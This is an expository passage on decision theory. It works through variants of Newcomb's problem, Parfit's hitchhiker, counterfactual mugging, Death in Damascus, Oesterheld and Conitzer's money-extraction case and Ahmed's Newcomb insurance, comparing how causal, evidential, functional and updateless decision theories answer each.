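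The agent's reasoning still matters, because it produces the agent's action. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed. If you see no good reason not to help, the prediction doesn't make your choice less free. They add that being unpredictable wouldn't make an agent free, since a simple machine can falsify every prediction it receives. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, uses our ability to defy announced predictions to argue that freedom is compatible with determinism.

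*Newcomb's Paradox* argues that if people choose by creating new knowledge, nobody can know the choice before someone has created that knowledge. A predictor can still simulate the person, but then the simulated person creates the knowledge and makes the choice first. The prediction therefore doesn't show that choosing is unnecessary.

If earlier causes ruled out free choice, they would do so whether or not anyone made a prediction, and an agent in a deterministic world would have no free choice about anything, including what to eat for lunch. Someone who thinks free choices have no determining causes can say that nobody could predict them perfectly. But a predictor could still usually be right, and the dispute between EDT and CDT doesn't require a perfect one.

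### Is the puzzle a version of the Liar paradox?

Slezak thinks that the problem itself is contradictory, so neither choice is right. He compares it to the Liar paradox, in which a sentence says of itself that it is false. His argument starts from two statements:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
2. The predictor predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which is impossible. Slezak describes Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself, with the predictor as a mirror. In his view, the other player only seems to be someone else, and this hides that agents are trying to include a prediction of their own choice in the reasoning that leads to it.

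The second statement describes a perfect predictor, but the first isn't part of Newcomb's problem, where the agent wants money and doesn't have to defy the forecast. The agent can take one box after the predictor expected one, or both after the predictor expected both, without contradiction. Two-boxers would like to take both boxes after a forecast of one. A perfect predictor rules this out, but their dominance argument doesn't require it to happen.

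Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the problem fails at an earlier stage, because describing the agent's situation leads to an endless regress. Slezak replies that the circularity is intelligible, just as the Liar sentence is. A simple program seems to be a counterexample to both views. If its only instruction is "take one box", a predictor can read it, fill box B and be certain of being right, provided the computer works properly. The whole description is finite and contains no contradiction. This program doesn't deliberate, but one that compared the payoffs before choosing could be just as easy to predict, as long as it didn't use the forecast to do the opposite.

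## What should an agent do when it already knows what the predictor did?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see the forecast because box B is opaque. If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see what the predictor did before choosing. Box B is full if the predictor expected one-boxing and empty if it expected two-boxing. An EDT agent that sees the million in box B takes both boxes, even if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

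### Four policies for transparent boxes

An agent that can see into box B needs a policy for when the box is full and for when it is empty. It can take one box or two in each case, so there are four possible policies. (Taking only box B when it is empty means leaving with nothing.) Suppose the predictor tries to forecast what the agent will actually do, and fills box B if it forecasts one-boxing. Each forecast determines what the agent sees, so we can check whether the agent then does what the predictor forecast.

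| If box B is full, the agent takes | If box B is empty, it takes | A forecast of one-boxing is | A forecast of two-boxing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | right | wrong |
| both boxes | both boxes | wrong | right |
| one box | both boxes | right | right |
| both boxes | one box | wrong | wrong |

An agent that always makes the same choice ignores what it sees, so exactly one forecast about it can be right.

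An agent that takes one box when box B is full and both when it is empty will make any prediction come true. A generous predictor could always fill the box for this agent and a mean one could always leave it empty, and both would have perfect records. So even if the agent knows the predictor is perfect, it can't tell whether it will get $1,000,000 or $1,000. If the predictor is mean, the agent can be sure of the million only with a policy of taking one box even when box B is empty. It would never have to carry out that part of the policy, because a perfect predictor would fill the box.

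No forecast can be right about an agent that takes both boxes when box B is full and only box B when it is empty, because this agent always does the opposite of what was predicted.

### Predicting only the response to a full box

Writers usually avoid these problems by limiting what the predictor forecasts. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees that both boxes are full. The forecast doesn't cover what the agent would do if it saw that box B was empty.

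| If box B is full, the agent takes | If box B is empty, it takes | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Average payoff with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $0 | $10,010 |

Each policy now has exactly one correct forecast, including the contrary agent's. The predictor forecasts that this agent would take both boxes if box B were full, so it leaves box B empty. The agent then takes only the empty box. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do with a full box, which the agent never saw.

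If the agent is a program, the predictor has to find out what the program returns for the input "box B is full". The predictor can do this even if the program never receives that input.

### What is there to compare if the predictor is perfect?

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* discusses a puzzle that remains even with a perfect predictor. If the agent sees the million, the predictor must have forecast that it would take one box on seeing it. The predictor can't be wrong, so the agent will take one box. Two-boxing would contradict the problem's description, so asking which choice is better seems to make no sense when only one can happen.

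Leong proposes that the agent compare its options as if it had forgotten what it saw and what it is going to do. Two possibilities are then consistent with a perfect predictor. The agent either sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000, or sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The first is better, so Leong recommends taking one box.

These payoffs depend on what the predictor forecasts about an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million, but a perfect predictor never shows the million to such an agent. Leong treats the predictor as working out how the agent would respond to an input that represents this impossible situation. Some people say instead that the agent might be inside the predictor's simulation, where a two-boxer can see the million. Leong replies that the predictor might foresee the choice without a full simulation, by reasoning about the agent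 in general terms.

Even if an agent forgets what is in the box, one-boxing is justified only if the comparison also includes agents that see an empty box. Leong calls it natural to widen the comparison from the agent that sees a million to the agent at the end of the problem, whatever it sees. But someone who thinks an agent should make the best of its actual situation will reject that step.

A CDT agent doesn't need to forget anything, because it can value an act that it is certain it won't perform. For example, it can work out that taking both boxes now would pay $1,001,000. Leong objects that this comparison describes an impossible agent, one that has been a one-boxer all along and then "magically" does something else at the moment of choice. CDT's defenders can answer that they hold the past fixed because the agent can't affect it.

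### How a small error rate helps

If the predictor is sometimes wrong, an agent can see the million and take both boxes without contradicting anything in the problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. Out of every 10,000 agents that would take both boxes on seeing a full box, about 100 see one and leave with $1,001,000. If half of all agents are of this kind and the other half would take one box, then 99% of the agents that see a full box take it alone. Seeing the million is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the agent will take one box.

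The agent can compare its options in two ways. After it sees that box B is full, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so two-boxing is $1,000 better regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Before looking, a policy of taking one box when box B is full and both when it is empty is worth $990,010, while a policy of always taking both is worth $11,000. As the error rate shrinks towards zero, the advantage of two-boxing after looking stays at $1,000, while the advantage of the one-boxing policy before looking approaches $999,000. Someone who treats a perfect predictor as the limit of very good ones would therefore still have to decide which comparison matters.

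CDT and EDT compare the options after the agent has seen what the boxes contain, so their agents take both boxes. When the box is opaque, an EDT agent takes only that box because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. Once the agent can see the million, taking one box just leaves it $1,000 poorer. UDT compares the options before the agent looks, so a UDT agent takes one box.

An FDT agent also takes one box, although it can see that box B is full. It considers what would follow if its decision function returned "both boxes" for the input "full box". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent would be looking at an empty box. If the function returned "one box" instead, the box would probably be full, which is better for the agent.

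EDT and CDT agents both take two boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and both usually get $1,000. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* uses this to argue against the common view that EDT is for people who want to end up rich and CDT is for people who care about causes. A one-boxer who defends EDT by pointing to the winnings in the opaque version must explain why winnings don't matter once the box is transparent.

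### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both transparent boxes would make the opposite choice in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make it pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and she leaves the agent behind if she thinks it won't pay. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent has reached the city, should it pay?

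A CDT agent doesn't pay, because it is already safe and paying would gain it nothing. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because paying would be evidence only of a $1,000 loss. If these agents know in the desert what they will do in the city, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them in the desert. FDT and UDT agents pay, so the driver usually rescues them.

To work out when a policy of paying is better, let V be the value of being rescued, F the fare, and r the driver's accuracy. Assume that her errors are symmetric, meaning that she is as likely to misjudge an agent that would pay as one that wouldn't. An agent that would pay gets a ride with probability r and then loses the fare, so its policy is worth r(V − F). An agent that wouldn't pay gets a ride only if the driver makes a mistake, so its policy is worth (1 − r)V. Paying is the better policy when

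r(V − F) > (1 − r)V

r > V/(2V − F)

Paying has a higher expected value than refusing if the driver's accuracy is above about 0.50025 for a $1,000 fare, or about 0.500025 for a $100 fare. At 99% accuracy and a fare of $1,000, paying is worth an expected $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000.

If the driver's accuracy is a for agents that would pay and b for agents that wouldn't, paying is better when a(V − F) > (1 − b)V. A kind driver who rescues everybody has a = 1 and b = 0, so refusing is better by the whole fare.

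Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind when both transparent boxes are full. In each case, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if somebody expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. The accuracy threshold also has the same formula, with V as the large prize and F as the small one. They suggest that people treat the cases differently because the money is more vivid with the boxes and death is more vivid with the driver. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who has just saved your life.

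The moral difference can affect the advice. Someone who would feel worse about breaking a promise than about losing $1,000 has a reason to pay under CDT too. Comparing the theories requires removing that reason, for instance by replacing the driver with a machine and having the agent burn the money instead of handing it over. Burning the money seems much less obviously right than paying the driver, which suggests that feelings about promises explain part of the appeal of paying.

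FDT recommends paying even if the driver doesn't think like the agent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma use similar decision functions, whereas the agent's function is only one input to the driver's decision. The paper adds that opponents in game theory commonly model each other this way.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker receives the ride before it has to pay, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case in which an agent that pays gets nothing in return. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent that it landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Omega is completely honest and can predict what the agent would do. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer, and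 the two will never meet again.

The agent didn't know about the game before the toss, so it had no chance to commit itself. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some world, so the agent might pay to help its counterparts in worlds where the coin landed heads. Nesov also rules out this reason for paying by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in almost all of these worlds.

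Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. This calculation assumes that Omega never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it has accuracy r, again with symmetric errors. An agent that would pay receives the reward with probability r if the coin lands heads, and always loses $100 if it lands tails. An agent that would refuse receives the reward after heads only if Omega misjudges it. Paying is the better policy when

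0.5 × 10,000r − 0.5 × 100 > 0.5 × 10,000(1 − r)

r > 0.505

For a reward R and a payment C, the threshold is 1/2 + C/(2R), which has the same form as EDT's threshold in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker's formula differs slightly because the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues it, whereas an agent that loses Omega's toss pays whether or not Omega would have predicted it correctly.

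The accuracy required also depends on the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads only 1% of the time, Omega's accuracy must be above 0.995 for paying to be the better policy. If it lands heads less than about 0.99% of the time, paying is the worse policy even if Omega is perfectly accurate.

| | Both transparent boxes are full | The hitchhiker has reached the city | Omega's coin has landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|
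| CDT | take both | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | take both | refuse | refuse |
| FDT | take one | pay | pay |
| UDT | take one | pay | pay |

A CDT agent refuses because paying won't cause it to receive anything. An EDT agent also refuses, since it already knows how the coin landed and paying can't be good news about that. A UDT agent pays because the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Under the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an FDT agent also pays, because it doesn't use what it has seen to rule out possibilities. It still counts the case where the coin landed heads, and in that case the output of its function determines whether it gets $10,000.

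CDT's verdict changes if the agent might be a conscious copy that Omega is using to make its prediction. Suppose Omega runs one copy if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, and the copy wants the original to have the money. The agent is then equally likely to be the original, whose payment costs $100, or the copy, whose payment causes Omega to give the original $10,000. A CDT agent pays, and its expected gain is $4,950. (Omega would then be lying to the copy about the coin, as Armstrong pointed out.)

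### The case for paying and the case against

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent version, and all three can be adapted to the driver. One begins with the observation that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if they knew the problem was coming and were able to commit. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. An agent that can do this doesn't need to foresee the problem or spend resources on arranging a commitment.

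The post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers an agent that can use escrow to commit itself. If taking both boxes would forfeit more than $1,000, the agent will prefer to take one. The author tentatively concludes that EDT recommends using the escrow, as long as the agent plans by predicting what it will want to do later, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. A resolute agent doesn't need the escrow, because it follows its plan even when it would now prefer to do something else. The agent in counterfactual mugging can't use escrow because it hears about the game too late.

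The argument from information is an objection to EDT. Economists generally hold that free information should never leave a rational agent expecting to do worse. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. With a 99% accurate predictor, a blindfold that turned the problem back into the opaque version would raise the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it.

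For Yudkowsky and Soares, the most important argument is that agents that would leave the $1,000 behind usually end up with more. They say it would be strange to want your daughter to follow one theory because it would give her a better life but believe that a different theory is correct.

The main argument against paying is that when an agent is certain what each option would give it, it should choose the one that gives it the most. William MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that pays in the city, or leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, knowingly takes the worse option. A one-boxer in the opaque version can at least say that it doesn't know what is in the box.

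Defenders of paying answer that agents who follow this principle rarely get to benefit from it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, only one refuser in a hundred reaches the city. This is a good reason to want to be an agent that pays. CDT's defenders can agree with that, but they deny that it is a reason to pay after arriving. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind its later self to an act that will be irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory correct if it advises agents to stop using it for future problems.

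Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* offered other reasons to pay. One suggested imagining that Omega instead says: "I'm sorry, I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated what you would do if I asked for $100, and you refused." You would then wish you were someone who pays. Both situations were equally likely before the coin toss, so you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked. Another commenter replied that the two situations are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

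A third commenter compared paying Omega to settling a debt. You are out when a lottery company comes to your house selling one of its last two tickets for $100. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys it for you, and it loses. Most people would probably think you should pay him back. But Bob is a friend you will see again, and you may want similar favours from him, whereas you will have no further dealings with Omega. Bob might also have given you the $10,000 even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him, while Omega's offer depends on what you would do after losing.

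Paying is easier to defend in the hitchhiker's case than in counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays the driver is alive, probably because it was willing to pay. An agent that pays Omega has lost $100 and would have benefited only if the coin had landed heads. A calculation made in advance recommends paying in both cases, so someone who would pay the driver but refuse Omega needs a reason to ignore the heads case. One possible reason is that the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, but the hitchhiker has also learned that it is safe by the time it decides whether to pay.

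UDT has to specify how much of its knowledge the agent should set aside. Instead of flipping a coin, Omega could check whether some distant digit of pi is odd. Even if the agent now knows that the digit is odd, it would have to choose the policy that looked best when it was still uncertain about this mathematical fact. If the agent must ignore everything it has learned, it must also ignore its evidence about which predictors exist and what they reward.

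### No-mega, who rewards refusers

Omega's honesty matters even without such unusual starting points. Suppose that before the game the agent assigns probability t to meeting an honest and accurate Omega, and 1 − t to meeting a swindler who tells the same story, always claims that the coin landed tails, and never pays. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950t − 100(1 − t), which is positive when t is above about 0.02. Being asked for money is evidence of a swindle, because the swindler always asks and the honest Omega asks only after tails. An agent that started with a 2% probability of honesty should lower it to about 1% when asked.

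That is a small amount of trust, but an honest and accurate Omega offering $10,000 may be much less likely than a swindler pretending to be one. An agent that has just lost the toss sees only a request for money, so it needs other evidence to trust Omega, perhaps from having watched other people win.

A being that rewards agents that would refuse to pay raises a harder problem. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* called it No-mega. It is as honest and accurate as Omega, but it doesn't ask for anything. It predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for $100 and the agent had never met No-mega. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

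Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p.

| | The agent would pay Omega | The agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It meets Omega | $4,950 on average | $0 |
| It meets No-mega | $0 | $10,000 |

Paying is the better policy when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p

p < about 0.331

If the two beings are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. The case for paying disappears once No-mega is about half as likely as Omega, because No-mega rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only after heads. A commenter who did a similar calculation set the payment at a tenth of the reward instead of a hundredth, and put the limit on No-mega's probability at 9/29, or about 0.31.

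One reply to critics of *Counterfactual Mugging* is that No-mega isn't a counterexample to UDT, because an agent that knows about both beings can compare their probabilities and choose the policy with the higher value. UDT then recommends refusing if No-mega is likely enough. That seems right, but it also means that UDT recommends paying only if the agent has some reason to think Omega is more likely than beings who reward the opposite policy.

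Another reply is that Omega has appeared by stipulation, so the agent commits to paying only in this situation, where Omega certainly exists and No-mega almost certainly doesn't. This would be a good reply for an agent that updates on what it sees, but an agent that fully updated would also take into account that the coin had landed tails, and would refuse to pay. A UDT agent chooses its policy from a standpoint where it hasn't yet met either being. No-mega rewards it according to what it would do on meeting Omega, even if that meeting never happens, so seeing Omega doesn't make No-mega irrelevant. Omega would have to show that No-mega was improbable from that earlier standpoint, which is much harder than showing that No-mega isn't present now.

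UDT and EDT differ in an important way in how they use observations of a predictor. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that worries about a predictor with the reverse rule can stop worrying after watching some games. A UDT agent can adopt a policy that depends on what it observes, but it must still take into account beings that reward the opposite policy in cases where it would have observed something else.

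Some commenters thought No-mega would have an opposite, a being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid Omega. If this being is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and the agent can decide as if only Omega existed, but the agent needs a reason to think they are equally likely. With the original payoffs, paying remains the better policy if No-mega's probability exceeds its opposite's by less than about half of Omega's probability. If the two beings give $1,000,000, the difference must be less than about half a percent of Omega's probability. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the probabilities of such beings that precisely.

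Extreme demands raise a similar doubt about the agent itself. Other commenters changed the story so that Omega offers enormous benefits after heads and asks the agent to murder 15 people after tails. One of them replied that an agent that seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Others objected that this avoids the question, and suggested a world where everyone knows Omega and has long seen it keep its promises. That record would give the agent more reason to trust Omega, but a UDT agent would still need to consider how likely such a world was to begin with.

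The hitchhiker is in a better position to judge these probabilities. A counterpart to No-mega in the desert would be a driver who rescues only people who would cheat other drivers. Someone who decides how to treat drivers before getting lost has a lifetime's experience of other people, and so has good reason to think that drivers who help trustworthy people are far more common than drivers who help cheats. Nobody has comparable experience of beings that pay people for what they would have done if a coin had landed differently.

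## When does a reliable predictor make causal decision theory unstable or costly?

A CDT agent can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem without guessing what the predictor did, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more after either forecast. In other problems, the best act depends on the forecast, so the agent has to estimate it. If the predictor is reliable, what the agent seems about to do is good evidence of the forecast, and each tentative decision can give the agent a reason to change its mind.

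### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A traveller will die if she meets Death at midnight. She can spend the night in Damascus, where she is now, or in Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he has predicted she will choose.

Let q be her probability that she will go to Aleppo, and let r be Death's accuracy. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then

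p = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

A CDT agent uses the same p whichever city she is considering, because her choice can't move Death. She expects to survive with probability p in Damascus and 1 − p in Aleppo. If Death is 99% accurate, her chances change as follows:

| Her probability of going to Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | Aleppo |
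| 0.1 | 10.8% | 89.2% | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 0.9 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Damascus |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | Damascus |

The more the traveller leans towards one city, the better the other looks. This effect is weaker when Death predicts less accurately. At 60% accuracy, if she is sure she will stay in Damascus, she gives herself a 40% chance of surviving there and a 60% chance in Aleppo. At 50%, her leanings are no evidence of where Death is.

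Yudkowsky and Soares add a cost of $1,000 for going to Aleppo. If the traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and is sure she will stay in Damascus, leaving appears to raise her chance of survival by 2r − 1, where r is the predictor's accuracy. That increase is worth more than the fare when r is above 0.5005, which is also the accuracy at which EDT and CDT start to disagree in Newcomb's problem. When r is lower, a CDT agent stays in Damascus and has no reason to reconsider, but when r is higher, being sure she will choose either city makes the other look better.

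An EDT agent stays however accurate Death's predictions are, because her chance of survival is 1 − r in either city and leaving would cost her $1,000. An FDT agent also stays if Death predicts by modelling her reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider staying obviously correct. They object that when a CDT agent expects to stay and therefore wants to leave, she is assuming that Death can foresee everything except her final change of mind.

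### Tossing a coin and deliberating to an equilibrium

Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should make only ratifiable decisions, meaning decisions that still look best supposing the agent has made them. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. When Death is reliable, neither city is a ratifiable choice for the traveller, but tossing a coin to decide may be. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, she survives half the time wherever he waits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Matching Pennies, a game in which each player does best to toss the coin if the other does too.

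The coin helps only if the traveller has one and Death doesn't punish her for using it. Without a coin, she can deliberate gradually, as Skyrms's agent did in Newcomb's problem, but using CDT. She stops when the two cities look equally good. With a fare of c and a life worth V, this happens when

q = 1/2 − c / (2V(2r − 1))

For a $1,000 fare and 99% accuracy, q is about 0.4995. She then gives herself a 49.95% chance of surviving in Damascus and a 50.05% chance in Aleppo, and the extra 0.1 percentage points are worth exactly the fare.

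This settles what she should believe but not which city she should go to. If Death can predict how she will break the tie, her real chance of survival is still 1%, and she pays for the journey whenever the tie-break sends her to Aleppo. As soon as she chooses a city, she will also wish she had chosen the other. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both argue that deliberation can end without settling on a city, but Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against her choice and Joyce disagrees. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to end with a choice.

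Their objection is stronger in a case Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather leave them alive than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He currently thinks he probably isn't one, so under CDT he should press it. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that tries to repair EDT, reports that its author's informal polls of philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly supported Egan's view that pressing is irrational. If Paul deliberates, he becomes more worried about being a psychopath as he leans towards pressing, and less worried as he leans away. He may end up undecided, although most people think he should leave the button alone.

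J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing how badly each option fails to be ratifiable. For each option, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and works out how much better or worse it then looks than the alternative. With a 99% accurate Death, staying looks $979,000 worse than leaving if the traveller supposes that she will stay, and leaving looks $981,000 worse than staying if she supposes that she will leave, so by this rule she should stay. The rule also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing always looks $1,000 better. Jack Spencer objects that in some other cases the rule forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that offers better prospects than any alternative.

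### An offer that costs CDT agents money

If Death predicts accurately, the traveller will probably die whatever decision theory she follows. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where the agent could avoid any loss by walking away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer can't randomise in a way the seller can't foresee.

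Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains $3. If she predicted that the buyer would take one box, she filled the other, and if she predicted that he would take neither, she filled both. The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes being full must therefore add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected profit of at least $0.50.

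But the box he buys is full only if the seller was wrong about him. If her accuracy is r, he receives $3 with probability 1 − r, so his average loss is

1 − 3(1 − r) = 3r − 2

| Seller's accuracy | Average contents of the box he buys | Average result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | gains $0.50 |
| 66.7% | $1.00 | breaks even |
| 75% | $0.75 | loses $0.25 |
| 100% | $0 | loses $1.00 |

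An EDT agent buys nothing if the seller's accuracy is above two thirds. A CDT agent also knows that the box he ends up buying will probably be empty, and he agrees with the seller about its value as soon as he has paid. But while he is choosing, he doesn't treat his choice of box as evidence about what is in it.

The seller can make money at lower accuracies by changing the prize. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave, he values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains only 94.5 cents on average.

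Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the offer into a Dutch book, a set of deals that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes, and he knows he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. An agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase.

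### How a causalist might answer the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causalist could give, including that nobody can predict a CDT agent in this situation. But the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance, and people are often predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

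Choosing a box by coin toss could protect the buyer, but CDT never gives him a reason to prefer it. He is willing to randomise only when the boxes look equally good, and then any other way of breaking the tie, such as alphabetical order, is just as good. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would choose a box without it.

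The causalist could instead accept the loss and deny that it matters, because CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also changes once the prediction has been made, and EDT's changes once the agent sees into the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing new. He just treats Tuesday's choice differently once it becomes his present choice. The causalist's reply also doesn't address the one-day offer.

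Ratifiability doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If the buyer supposes he will decline, he should conclude that both boxes are probably full and buy one. A version of CDT that chooses a policy in advance would save the $0.20 on Monday, but it would still buy a box when there is no Monday offer. It could also make the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depend on something trivial. If the agent had decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined the agent, that decision could serve as the moment for choosing a policy, and the agent would one-box.

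A more promising change is to have the buyer judge each option by its worst expected result under several sets of probabilities, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. The first box is probably empty under one set and the second is probably empty under another, so he declines both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better under every set. The same rule would keep the traveller in Damascus, since the worst case in either city is death and leaving also costs $1,000. But the buyer would refuse both bets even though he is certain that at least one would win, and many theorists think that a rational agent should always accept one bet of such a pair.

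### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed designed another case, Newcomb insurance, to answer a common argument for two-boxing. According to a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument relies on the principle that an option is irrational if you know it leaves you worse off, in your actual situation, than some alternative you can identify. One-boxers violate this principle, but Ahmed argues that CDT agents can violate the corresponding principle for a sequence of choices.

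His opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the other box is always empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor is 75% accurate. The total payoffs are:

| What the agent does | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
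|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one box, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. Once the agent has taken its boxes, betting "right" gains $5 on average and betting "wrong" loses $5, so EDT and CDT both recommend betting "right". But whether it took one box or both, an agent that bets "right" would have done $50 better, whatever the forecast, by making the other choice of boxes and betting "wrong".

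Ahmed accepts that an EDT agent is open to the same criticism. It takes one box and bets "right", which it values at $85. He argues that if "you could have done better" doesn't refute CDT here, it doesn't refute one-boxing in Newcomb's problem either. A causalist can reply that the principle applies only to choices the agent controls directly. The agent can't choose both stages at once, so each choice has to be judged when it is made.

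### Could anyone run Newcomb insurance?

In his 2026 paper, Neal argues that no ordinary method of prediction could produce this case. He considers a CDT agent that compares whole plans and rules out the two that are always $50 worse. Taking one box and betting "wrong" guarantees $75. Taking both and betting "wrong" has an expected value of 200p − 25 dollars, where p is the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, so it is the better plan when p is above 0.5. But p falls to 0.2 as the agent becomes sure that it will take both boxes, and the plan is then worth $15. If the agent instead becomes sure that it will take one, p rises to 0.8 and taking both looks better again, at $135.

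Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the agent doesn't know exactly when time will run out. It keeps pressing the button as its beliefs change, so the final choice depends on the timing of the last press, which a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts. If the choice is effectively a coin toss, the agent should expect the predictor to be right only half the time. It should then bet "wrong" at the second stage, as it had planned, and the conflict between the stages disappears.

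If the predictor uses a conscious simulation, Neal finds that a CDT agent can settle on taking one box and betting "right", for a payoff of close to $125. But he doubts that a simulation could stay accurate while someone was changing their mind so often.

Neal's argument works best against agents that compare whole plans. An agent that foresees it will bet "right" doesn't go back and forth. It takes one box if p starts above one half, and leaning that way raises p further. If p starts lower, it settles on both boxes in the same way. A predictor would then need to know only the agent's first impression. Neal doubts that people would let a first impression decide for them once they noticed its influence, but this doesn't show that nobody would. His argument is also about people, whereas a simple program can break ties by a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the program without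 simulating a mind. Neal suggests that similar reasoning might rule out Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer, but he leaves this open.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Two-boxers usually win far less than one-boxers, so one-boxers ask them, "Why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers use the question as a name for the argument from winnings. Causalists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality.

One-boxers can't entirely dismiss this reply, because a decision problem could be designed to reward people simply for following a rival theory, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. He describes a case involving choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

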